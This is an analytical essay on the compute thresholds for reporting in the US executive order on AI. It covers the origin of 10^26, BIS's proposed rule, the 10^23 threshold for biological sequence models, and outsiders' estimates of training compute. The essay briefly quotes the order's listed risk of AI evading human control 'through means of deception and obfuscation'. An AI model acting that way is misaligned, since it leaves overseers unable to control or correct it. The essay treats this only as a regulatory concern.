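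Number formats left more room for argument in the threshold for clusters, because the order referred to a "theoretical maximum" without naming a format. About 100,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, and about 50,000 do at 8 bits. Nvidia's highest advertised speed also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate by skipping some calculations involving zeros, and at that speed 25,000 chips are enough. Clark points out that sparsity is generally irrelevant to training, and that a reader could not work this out from the manufacturer's data sheet alone. An owner with 30,000 chips could therefore have reached different conclusions about whether it had to report, depending on which line of the data sheet it used.

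### Where the number came from

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The best evidence comes from what officials told journalists and researchers at the time.

MeriTalk's *White House Acting Aggressively to Fulfill AI EO* reported that an unnamed senior official said on a press call, the day Biden signed the order, that the requirement would not cover systems trained by graduate students or professors. The official's "understanding" was that it would not cover anything then on the market either, because it was mainly meant for "the next generation of models". CIO Dive links the same remark to the 10^26 threshold.

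A second account is slightly stronger. *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), an article in Time, cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended a briefing before the order's release. According to Scharre, an official said the administration had set the threshold so that it would miss current models but probably catch the next generation of the most advanced ones. This is a statement of intention, although it is second-hand.

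The aim of the threshold is reasonably well documented, but no official explained publicly why the number was 10^26 rather than, say, 5 × 10^25, or connected it to a particular dangerous ability. The official on the press call described it as "a threshold of capability", although it measured the computation used in training, not capability.

The usual explanation starts from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, but the research organisation Epoch estimated it at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists a nearly identical 2.2 × 10^25. The threshold was therefore almost five times the best available estimate for the largest well-known model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that training compute for notable models had been doubling every six months. At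 that rate, developers would go from GPT-4's total to 10^26 in a little over 13 months, a plausible gap between one generation of models and the next.

On this account, officials took the operation count of the largest model they knew of and rounded up to the next power of ten. This is an inference, but it fits what Scharre heard, and it would have been a sensible way to choose. A threshold just above GPT-4's estimated total would have started an argument over whether GPT-4 was covered, because counting failed runs and repeated calculations can together double a total. The chosen threshold is nearly five times the GPT-4 estimate, so the model would fall below it even if its total were doubled.

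The number had also appeared in print before the order. *Frontier AI Regulation* mentions 10^26 three times:

- as an amount of compute perhaps greater than any model's so far;
- as an example of a threshold above which a foundation model would count as potentially dangerous;
- as an example of a line below which a model would be exempt.

But the paper does not recommend the figure. It introduces it with "for example" and "(say)", and states just before the second use that "we do not have a definite recommendation". It argues for using compute because models trained with more of it tend to have broader and deeper abilities, and so are more likely to have dangerous ones. It gives no calculation that leads to 10^26.

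The order's drafters probably knew the paper or a source that it also drew on. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping non-experts to create biological or chemical weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition lists the same three examples in the same sequence, and the wording of the last is almost identical. The paper's other example, highly persuasive disinformation, does not appear in the order. This overlap makes it likely that the drafters took the 10^26 figure from the same place, but they could also have chosen it independently, since it is the obvious round number above GPT-4's training compute.

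An earlier proposal came closer to the order's legal design. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND and a former White House National Security Council staff member, testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023. His testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters.

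Matheny did not define a bit operation. If he meant the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, his threshold for training runs equals about 6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits or 1.25 × 10^26 at 8 bits, both close to the order's figure. That measure would also have dealt with the problem of number precision. His threshold for clusters was much stricter than the order's 10^20 operations per second, which would take 25,000 H100s to reach even on the most generous reading.

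In an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Biden White House, recalled that he arrived there in 2021 already convinced that computing power was important, though he couldn't prove it to anyone. That helps explain why the administration would think of measuring compute, but not why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

Other people have offered reasons for a threshold just above existing models, but these are more useful as arguments for such a threshold than as evidence of why the order set one there. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5. It argues that GPT-4 could not design bioweapons and that the most capable language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably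 appear first in models larger than any so far. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, defended the 10^26 figure in a 2024 state bill on similar grounds. In a letter that ABC News quoted, he called it a clear way to exclude models that evidence had shown to be incapable of critical harm.

This reasoning holds only if the existing models were safe enough. *Data-Centric AI Governance* disputes that, arguing that some of the largest models were already capable enough to be used in harmful activities, though all of them fell below the US threshold. It calls the number arbitrary. In notes on the order from his think tank, CNAS (2023), Scharre called the three risks in the definition "somewhat speculative", but thought that early signs in the best models suggested that later systems could pose them. That view is a reason to want reports on the next generation, whether or not the threshold was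 set at exactly the right level.

The European Union set its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25, a tenth of the US figure and less than half of the estimate for GPT-4. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes 10^26 as above the frontier, where new abilities are hard to predict, and 10^25 as at the frontier, where models might already be dangerous. At the six-month doubling rate, compute would grow from the lower threshold to the higher one in about 20 months. By Clark's method, a training run would cost $10 million at the EU threshold and $104 million at the US one, and he predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. The EU also imposed heavier duties than the US order did, including assessing and reducing risks.

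### The practical case for counting compute

The practical arguments for using compute as a legal trigger are that a company can predict how much it will use, that counting it takes little judgement, and that the threshold leaves out small developers. Whether more compute makes a model more dangerous is a separate question.

*Frontier AI Regulation* makes all of these points. A developer spending $100 million on chips has strong technical and financial reasons to plan its training compute carefully, so its forecast of the total should be reliable.

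The cost of the compute also means that a developer over the threshold can afford the paperwork. A university group with $1 million to spend on H100s, at the price and efficiency assumed earlier, could perform about 7 × 10^23 operations, which is less than 1 per cent of the threshold, so it could tell without a lawyer whether it was covered. The paper emphasises this certainty because small and academic developers add little to the overall risk and a vague rule would burden them most.

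A company can also count operations without first settling what makes a model dangerous. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told ABC News that the count was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". He overstated the consensus, but critics of the threshold have had trouble naming another measure that a company could know before training.

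The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected, in a podcast that ABC News quoted, that training a model that cures cancer might take 10^26 operations. This would be a serious objection to a ban, but it is a weak one to a reporting requirement. A threshold can be fairly crude if crossing it only triggers a duty to report. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats reporting of this kind as one of the main functions a compute threshold can serve.

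A more awkward problem is that companies can deliberately stay below the threshold. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that it might encourage companies to get similar performance from slightly less compute, particularly if they thought that reporting would expose trade secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that commercially and strategically vital information about compute may become a prime target for espionage once regulators hold it. Still, a company planning to use far more compute than the threshold would gain little by cutting back that much to avoid reporting.

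The government also had no independent way to check a company's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that officials can run a reporting system based on compute, but stresses that nobody tested the accuracy of the reports against a company determined to mislead. The duty to report clusters offered a partial check, since a cluster's speed and age limit how much training it can have done. A company could not plausibly report a run too large for its machines. Underreporting would have been much harder to catch, because the order did not require owners to report what they had used their clusters for.

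### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024 was Commerce's only published attempt to replace the interim conditions, and it kept the two main numbers.

| | Order's interim conditions | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
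| Biological sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single datacenter | No condition |

BIS did not explain the changes to the cluster conditions. The higher network speed would have excluded some older or slower clusters, while dropping the single-site condition would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings or campuses and removed an easy way to avoid reporting. Adding the words "without sparsity" cleared up part of the confusion over Nvidia's data sheets by ruling out the reading under which 25,000 H100s would be enough to reach the threshold. BIS still did not choose a number format, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been over the threshold at 8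 bits and under it at 16.

The regulation's text did not include the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. BIS said in the request for comments that this threshold was still a requirement of the order and that it would handle it in a separate survey, so the threshold remained but was outside the quarterly reporting system.

The rule dealt with one of the counting problems by defining training to include fine-tuning, such as using human feedback to improve a model's answers. But it had companies count operations per training run instead of per model. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, stopped, and later trained it with 9 × 10^25 more would have been well over the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, it could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold. The rule defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data",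 which did not specify where one process ends and another begins. The rule also did not address synthetic data, failed runs or repeated calculations.

It was clearer about who had to report and when. It defined "company" to include universities and research centres, and extended the reporting duty to the foreign branches of US organisations. After notifying BIS of a run or a cluster, a company would have had 30 days to answer the agency's questions. It would then have had to send an update every quarter for seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to add.

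BIS could not publish the companies' survey answers. It supported its judgement that few if any models in use exceeded the threshold by citing Epoch's April 2024 public count of large models. Its public case for keeping 10^26 therefore relied on the same kind of outside estimate as the original comparison with GPT-4.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order. The interim conditions were therefore the only ones that ever applied to the reporting duty.

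## The lower threshold for models trained on biological sequence data

The order's interim conditions also covered any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. This lower threshold applied to a different field, where many developers are academic laboratories and most developers publish their models' weights.

### What biological sequence models do

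DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and proteins are chains of amino acids, of which 20 kinds are common. Biologists write both as strings of letters, so a model can learn from them much as it learns from text. It predicts the next letter, or letters hidden in the middle of the string, and adjusts its parameters when it is wrong. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025) calls models that learn from proteins "protein language models" and those that learn from DNA "genomic language models".

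Learning to fill in missing letters is useful because evolution has removed most sequences that do not work. A model that can guess a missing amino acid has learned something about how proteins fold and what they do. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes models that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, design new proteins, estimate how tightly two molecules bind, or find the stretches of DNA that control genes. Some of these models are built for a single task, while others learn from sequences in general and researchers then fine-tune them for specific tasks.

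*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers used protein language models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how well variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines. Such predictions could also help an attacker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the main fears as designing new pathogens or toxins and altering known ones to get past safety checks.

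Biological tools pose a different danger from the one usually associated with chatbots. Halstead explains in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a 2024 article for the research organisation GovAI, that a chatbot might help a novice do what experts can already do, whereas a biological tool might help an expert do something nobody could do before.

### Reasons for the lower number

Neither the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) nor BIS's proposed rule gives a reason for 10^23. The concern behind the number is well documented. CSET found provisions on biological weapons in the parts of the order on testing, reporting, federal data and consumer protection, as well as a further section on biological risk. It also pointed out that the lower threshold meant more oversight for biological models than for general-purpose ones, but this does not explain why the drafters chose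 that number.

The threshold was a guess, because the order set it before the government had the evidence to choose one. The order's section on biological risk directed the Department of Homeland Security to identify which types of model posed the greatest risks, and the Department of Defense to commission a National Academies study on AI and biological threats. An interim number was defensible while that work went on.

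The threshold for biological models is probably lower because they are trained with less compute. In early 2024, leading biological models such as Meta's ESM2-15B had taken 10^22 operations or more, and the largest that Epoch AI found had taken less than 1 per cent of 10^26, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed the whole field. The drafters may have picked 10^23 the way they seem to have picked 10^26, by taking the next power of ten above the leading US models. One Chinese model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was already above 10^23 when Biden signed the order. Either the drafters did not know about it or they did not mind, since a US reporting duty would not have reached its developers anyway.

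A second plausible reason is that biological models concentrate their training on the subject of concern. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about half as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B took, but on text about many subjects. A model trained only on proteins may need less compute than a general model to develop a worrying biological skill.

One advantage of the 10^26 threshold is that only rich companies can reach it, but smaller organisations can reach the 10^23 threshold for biological models. At the price and efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, 10^23 operations take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost $139,000. A hundred chips could finish in 29 days. A university group with $1 million to spend on computing could pay for about seven times as many operations. BIS assured small organisations that its proposed rule would affect only well-resourced technology companies, but it could not have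 given the same assurance about the separate survey it planned for biological models.

It is also unclear whether universities had to report. The order required "companies" to report models, but "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" to report computing clusters. This difference in wording suggests that a university laboratory training a genomic model did not have to report it. BIS's proposed definition of "company" included universities, but the proposed rule containing that definition did not include the biological threshold.

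As of August 2024, Halstead found no UK requirements aimed at biological tools, and thought the EU's AI Act covered them only if developers combined them with general-purpose models.

### Which models passed 10^23

Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred biological sequence models in early 2024. The one that stood out was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on a trillion tokens, each of them one amino acid:

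6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 operations

The hardware records allow a rough check. The developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023, or about 3 million chip-hours. For the chips to perform 6 × 10^23 operations in total over that time, each had to average 5.5 × 10^13 per second, about 18 per cent of its maximum speed. That is low but believable, particularly if the chips were idle for some of the period. Training continued afterwards, so the final total was probably higher.

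More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch also estimated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 each year over the previous six years. At ninefold annual growth, a laboratory training models with 10^22 operations would reach 10^23 in just over a year, and the threshold would soon have covered much of the field.

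Several larger models followed. EvolutionaryScale, a US start-up, announced ESM3 in June 2024 and put the training compute of its largest version at 1.07 × 10^24 operations. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a genomic model, in two main sizes in February 2025. In the table, the totals for Evo 2 are estimated with the rule of thumb, and the token count for ESM3 is inferred from its stated compute.

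| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.01 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

The smaller Evo 2 falls almost exactly on the threshold. Its parameter count of seven billion is rounded, and if the true count were 6.9 billion, the total would be just under 10^23 operations. The rule of thumb is not accurate enough to determine whether the model exceeds the threshold. For a model this close, Commerce would have needed the counting instructions it never issued.

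Trump had revoked the order by the time Evo 2 appeared. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that developers had built genomic models above the threshold and no longer had to report them.

While the order was in force, ESM3 was the model most likely to fall under the reporting requirement. In August 2024, Halstead counted three publicly known models above 10^23 operations (xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica), but wrote that the requirement might apply to only one existing model, which he did not name. xTrimoPGLM-100B is Chinese and Galactica was trained mostly on text, which leaves ESM3. It is not publicly known whether EvolutionaryScale reported it.

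The expected rapid increase in the number of models above the threshold did not occur. Between xTrimoPGLM-100B in July 2023 and Evo 2 in February 2025, the highest total in the table rose less than fourfold. Ninefold annual growth would have raised it to about 2 × 10^25 operations. In a 2025 update for Epoch AI covering more than 360 biological models, Villalobos and Atanasov found that training compute and dataset sizes grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that.

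The two Epoch findings conflict less than they seem to. The first survey excluded the smallest models and fitted a single growth rate to the whole period, so it could not have shown a change in the rate partway through. The later finding deserves more weight because it is based on far more models.

A limited supply of protein sequences may partly explain the slowdown. ESM3 was trained on 2.78 billion proteins, over a third of the estimated 7.5 billion unique sequences in public databases, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a comment on the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance. The main protein databases were growing by 20 per cent a year or less. A shortage of protein data would not explain a slowdown in genomic models, because far more DNA data is available to train them.

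### What "primarily biological sequence data" covered

The lower threshold applied only if the training data were "primarily" biological sequences. The order gives no method for measuring this. The natural reading is more than half, and Epoch AI read it that way.

The lower threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Meta trained Galactica-120B, a language model for scientists released in 2022, on scientific text along with databases of proteins and other biological sequences, using more than 10^23 operations. Epoch concluded that the model probably fell outside the lower threshold because most of its data were not biological, and it was far below the higher one. A text model later fine-tuned on proteins would usually fall outside the lower threshold for the same reason.

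Epoch also considered a much larger general-purpose model, trained with 10^25 operations on about 10 trillion tokens. Suppose the developer included every known protein sequence:

- 7 billion sequences × 200 amino acids each = 1.4 trillion tokens;
- 1.4 trillion ÷ 10 trillion = 14 per cent of the training data;
- 14 per cent of 10^25 = 1.4 × 10^24 operations spent on proteins.

The developer would have used more compute on proteins than EvolutionaryScale used for the whole of ESM3, and 14 times the amount that triggered a report for a purely biological model. It would still have had nothing to report, because 86 per cent of the data were not protein data and the total compute was a tenth of the general threshold. Epoch suggests that such a model might match or exceed smaller, purely biological ones. Nobody can be sure of that from the arithmetic, since the same parameters also have to store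 what the model learns from text, but the lack of a reporting requirement is a serious gap in a rule meant to find biological risk.

A developer could also have used the gap deliberately, by adding slightly more text than protein to the training data of a protein model just over 10^23 operations. This would have cost roughly $140,000 extra and taken the model out of the category. The word "primarily" therefore made the lower threshold much easier to avoid than the higher one.

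Even an honest developer could have had trouble working out the share of biological data, because the order did not specify whether to count tokens or characters. Protein models usually treat each amino acid, written as a single letter, as one token, while a token of English averages about four characters. A dataset that is half protein and half English by tokens is therefore only about a fifth protein by characters.

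A better rule would have counted the operations spent on biological sequences, regardless of their share of the total. It would have covered Epoch's hypothetical model and removed the incentive to add text. It would also have covered any model trained with more than 10^25 operations if 1 per cent of its data were biological sequences, so a regulator might have wanted a threshold higher than 10^23.

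The word "sequence" also restricts which models the lower threshold covers. Some of the design tools that Hie reviews are trained on the positions of atoms in molecules, and others on measurements of which genes are active in a cell, neither of which is a sequence in the ordinary sense. ESM3 was trained on the structures and functions of proteins as well as their sequences. The order defines a broader term, "omics", that includes nucleic acids, proteins and metabolites, but the drafters did not use it in the threshold.

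### Whether biological models could meet the definition in section 3(k)

A narrow biological model cannot meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, because it is useful in too few contexts. EVEscape, for example, does little besides forecast how viruses may evade immunity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wanted the government's guidance to cover biological models explicitly, agreed that narrow ones fell outside the definition and needed different rules.

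The center argued that ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM-100B did meet the definition, and it checked ESM3 against each clause. The largest version of ESM3 clearly meets two of them, since EvolutionaryScale trained it with self-supervision and it has 98 billion parameters. The next largest version has only 7 billion parameters, which is too few to qualify.

Whether ESM3 meets the clauses on broad data and wide contexts is debatable. The center argues that ESM3 ranges across biology as a language model ranges across language. This overstates ESM3's breadth, since people write about every subject and a protein database covers only one. But the order does not specify how wide a "wide range" must be, and EvolutionaryScale advertised uses in medicine, biological research and clean energy. Hie also counts ESM3 among biology's foundation models, using a definition that requires general ability across many tasks.

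The argument is weakest on whether the model is dangerous. The center pointed out that EvolutionaryScale had removed viral sequences, and those of officially listed dangerous agents and toxins, from the training data of ESM3-open, the small version whose weights it published. The removal suggests the company saw a risk, but it does not show that the model performed at a high level on dangerous tasks. The center acknowledged that no public study had measured how much such models add to the risk of misuse.

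The definition's example about weapons is also a poor fit, because it concerns novices. Halstead thought in 2024 that novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully, since the tools require both scientific knowledge and programming skill.

If companies had to report only models that both met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and used more than 10^23 operations in training, the biological threshold would have applied to perhaps two models worldwide in 2024, one of them Chinese.

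The second draft of NIST AI 800-1, guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, left smaller, specialised models out of its scope. Three months earlier, the institute's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) had asked researchers and companies how they developed and used such models responsibly.

### How well compute indicates biological risk

A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find the most capable general-purpose sequence models. Protein language models in general have improved a lot with larger training runs, and Epoch AI reports that xTrimoPGLM-100B outperforms the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks.

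Many worrying tools, however, are not of that kind. Halstead expected compute to be a less reliable sign of risk for biological tools than for language models because biological tools vary so much. Some predict structures, some score mutations, and others run laboratory equipment. A modest model built for a sensitive task could pose more risk than a huge one built for a harmless task. Halstead called the strength of the relationship between compute and risk an open question, and in 2024 he had no published risk assessments to test it with.

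A later assessment by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, supports him. They rated 57 leading biological tools by their dangerous capabilities and potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they placed 13 in the "Red" category, of high concern, and 15 in "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. Halstead had found only three models above 10^23 operations, one of them mostly a text model. Even allowing for a few more since then, most of the 13 were probably below the threshold. The ratings therefore suggest that the threshold is a poor filter for the tools experts worry about, though they are expert judgements about what tools could enable rather than measurements of harm.

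Finding the right model would also have told the government little about its dangers. The order asked for the results of any red-team tests relating to biological weapons. Testers can ask a chatbot for information that experts already have and see whether it answers, but a successful test of a design tool might create a dangerous design that did not exist before, and proving that the design works could mean making it in a laboratory. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested testing on harmless stand-ins. Halstead preferred that governments review the published research on existing tools and keep the results private, which is safer and cheaper but happens after the tools are released.

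The questions about protecting a model's weights were also better suited to chatbots. Most developers in Epoch's first survey had made their weights freely available, so the weights could no longer be protected after release. Fewer than 3 per cent of the models that Villalobos and Atanasov examined had any safeguards against misuse, although the most capable ones had more. A report on such a model would have been useful mainly as an early warning before the developer published it.

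The thresholds also applied to each model separately, although biologists often use several together. A researcher might design a protein with one model and improve it with another. Language models can now do some of this work for the user. RAND tested how well seven leading AI agents chose suitable biological tools, and studied how the agents worked with ESM3 and EVEscape. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum identified the interaction between frontier systems and biological tools as a source of risk. An agent that lets a novice use a specialist tool makes that tool more dangerous without changing its training compute.

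### Controlling the data instead

Some researchers would rather control the data that models learn from. Pannu and colleagues say one barrier to more capable biological models is a shortage of functional data, which describe what a sequence does in a living system. Computing power is easy to rent, but producing these data takes skilled laboratory work.

The best evidence for the approach comes from models whose developers left viral data out of training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that excluding viral proteins from ESM3's training data noticeably reduced its performance on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model predicted the fitness of viruses that infect humans poorly.

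These results are also evidence against the compute threshold. The larger Evo 2 used 22 times the compute that would have triggered a report, yet it was weak in the area that worried the government most. Its developers made it weak there by choosing different training data, and a count of operations would not have revealed the weakness.

Fine-tuning partly reversed the weakness. When some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses, it became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that filtering the training data cannot by itself prevent harmful fine-tuning. If a model's weights are public, leaving data out of its training protects only against people who don't have that data.

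Bloomfield and colleagues take this as a reason to control access to the data themselves. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The higher levels would cover data about viruses, with tighter rules for data more useful for making a human pandemic worse. At the strictest levels, researchers would run their programs at a secure computing facility and take away only results that had passed a check. An independent board would write the rules, scientists could appeal its decisions, and the restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

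The proposal is much narrower than a compute threshold. Viral proteins make up about 2 per cent of the entries in UniProtKB, a leading protein database, and only some of those come from dangerous viruses. A laboratory that trained an enormous model on plant enzymes would have no obligations under the proposal. The burden would fall on virologists, who would need permission to use some of the data in their own field, and on whoever paid for secure facilities with enough chips to train large models.

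The scheme also assumes that functional data are the most sensitive, which may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. If large models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, the levels would have to change, and the restrictions would spread to data that many more scientists use. The governance plan applies only to newly created data, so the viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. Data also cross borders easily, so the rules would need to apply in every country with a major biology programme.

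Data controls would not have replaced the reporting duty, because a government cannot learn from them who is building which models. But they address the cause of the danger more directly than the threshold of 10^23 operations did. A reporting rule could have required developers to report any model trained on restricted pathogen data, whatever its size. That would have covered a small model fine-tuned on data from dangerous viruses, which the order missed, and excluded a large one trained without virus data.

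## Which general-purpose models passed 10^26

While the order was in force, outside researchers knew of no general-purpose model above 10^26 operations. The first one they identified was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. Few others are publicly known to have passed the threshold since. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year were below it. Nearly all other training compute figures are outsiders' estimates, because the leading companies keep theirs secret.

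### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI, whose count of large models BIS had relied on, estimates training compute using one of three methods, depending on what the developer has revealed.

Some developers publish their parameter and token counts. The rule of thumb then gives the total, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B.

If those counts are secret, the number of chips and the length of the run may still be known. OpenAI never published either for GPT-4, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that put the run at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days, the sum is:

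- 25,000 chips × 95 days ≈ 2.05 × 10^11 chip-seconds;
- at the A100's maximum of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, 6.4 × 10^25 operations;
- at a third of the maximum, 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

The last figure matches Epoch's estimate. The calculation is uncertain mainly because developers seldom reveal what fraction of the maximum speed their chips reached. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes 20 to 60 per cent, based on past models. For GPT-4, that range would give a total between 1.3 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 operations, even if the leaked data were exactly right.

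Training compute can also be estimated from a model's cost instead of details about the chips used. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch works backwards from the model's test scores:

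1. It collects scores on standard benchmarks, both for the secretive model and for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score.
3. It finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the secretive model's score.
4. It takes the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

Newer models get higher scores from the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It tested the method by hiding a model's known training compute and estimating it from the other models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 operations, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, it gave more than four times the true figure.

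An average error of a factor of 2.2 is tolerable for tracking a trend across many models, but much too large for deciding whether a particular model with an estimate of 5 × 10^25 passed the legal threshold of 10^26. These estimates also cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts ability, because the method assumes it does.

Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extra calculation raises their scores without adding to their training compute, so the estimates would be misleading. Epoch's list therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch says only that they probably took more than 10^25 operations to train.

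### Training runs under the order

In October 2024, three months before the revocation, Epoch AI wrote in *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) that it believed no model in its data had passed 10^26 operations, and that it expected the top models to do so that year or the next. It based this judgement on best estimates, and the database's middle grade of confidence allowed for errors of up to a factor of ten. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25, was within a factor of two of the threshold. A model could therefore have passed 10^26 earlier, though nobody has produced evidence that one did.

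xAI released Grok-3 after Trump revoked the order, but it almost certainly trained at least part of the model while the order was in force, and probably passed 10^26 operations in that time too. Epoch AI uses 100 days as a typical length for the largest training runs and names Grok-3 and GPT-4 as examples. Even if xAI had finished training on the last day of February 2025, a 100-day run would have begun around 20 November 2024, two months before the revocation. At a steady pace, a run of 4.6 × 10^26 operations passes 10^26 after 22 days, which would have been about 12 December.

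The duty to report applied even before a model crossed the 10^26 threshold, because section 4.2(a) also covered planned training. A company that planned to use 4.6 × 10^26 operations therefore had plans to report before training began.

xAI's hardware would have triggered a report as well. Performing 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days takes an average of 5.3 × 10^19 per second. At 40 per cent efficiency, the cluster's theoretical maximum would be about 1.3 × 10^20, which is over the order's threshold of 10^20 for clusters. The public does not know whether xAI reported the cluster, the plan or neither.

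OpenAI may have been in the same position with GPT-4.5, also released in February 2025. Epoch AI, in estimating OpenAI's spending on compute, assumes that one large run, apparently this model's, lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September, presumably of 2024. If so, OpenAI finished the run about four months before the order was revoked.

The administration wanted a threshold that would exclude the models of 2023 and cover the next generation. On this evidence, the 10^26 threshold roughly did so. The order lapsed after developers had trained the first models above it but before they released them.

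### The estimates for 2023 to 2025

Most of the figures in this table come from a list that Epoch AI compiled around mid-2025, with its own confidence labels. The Grok 4 figure comes from a later Epoch AI overview, which gives no confidence label.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Chips and time |
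| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Chips, time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
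| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | "Very likely" | OpenAI's training strategy |

Only the two Grok models are clearly above 10^26 operations. Each would still exceed the threshold if its estimate were 2.2 times too high.

The benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a round figure of $200 million for the model's main training run. At the price and efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, 10^26 operations cost $139 million, so $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. This is about 2.2 times the benchmark estimate, and benchmark estimates are off by that factor on average, so the two figures do not really conflict.

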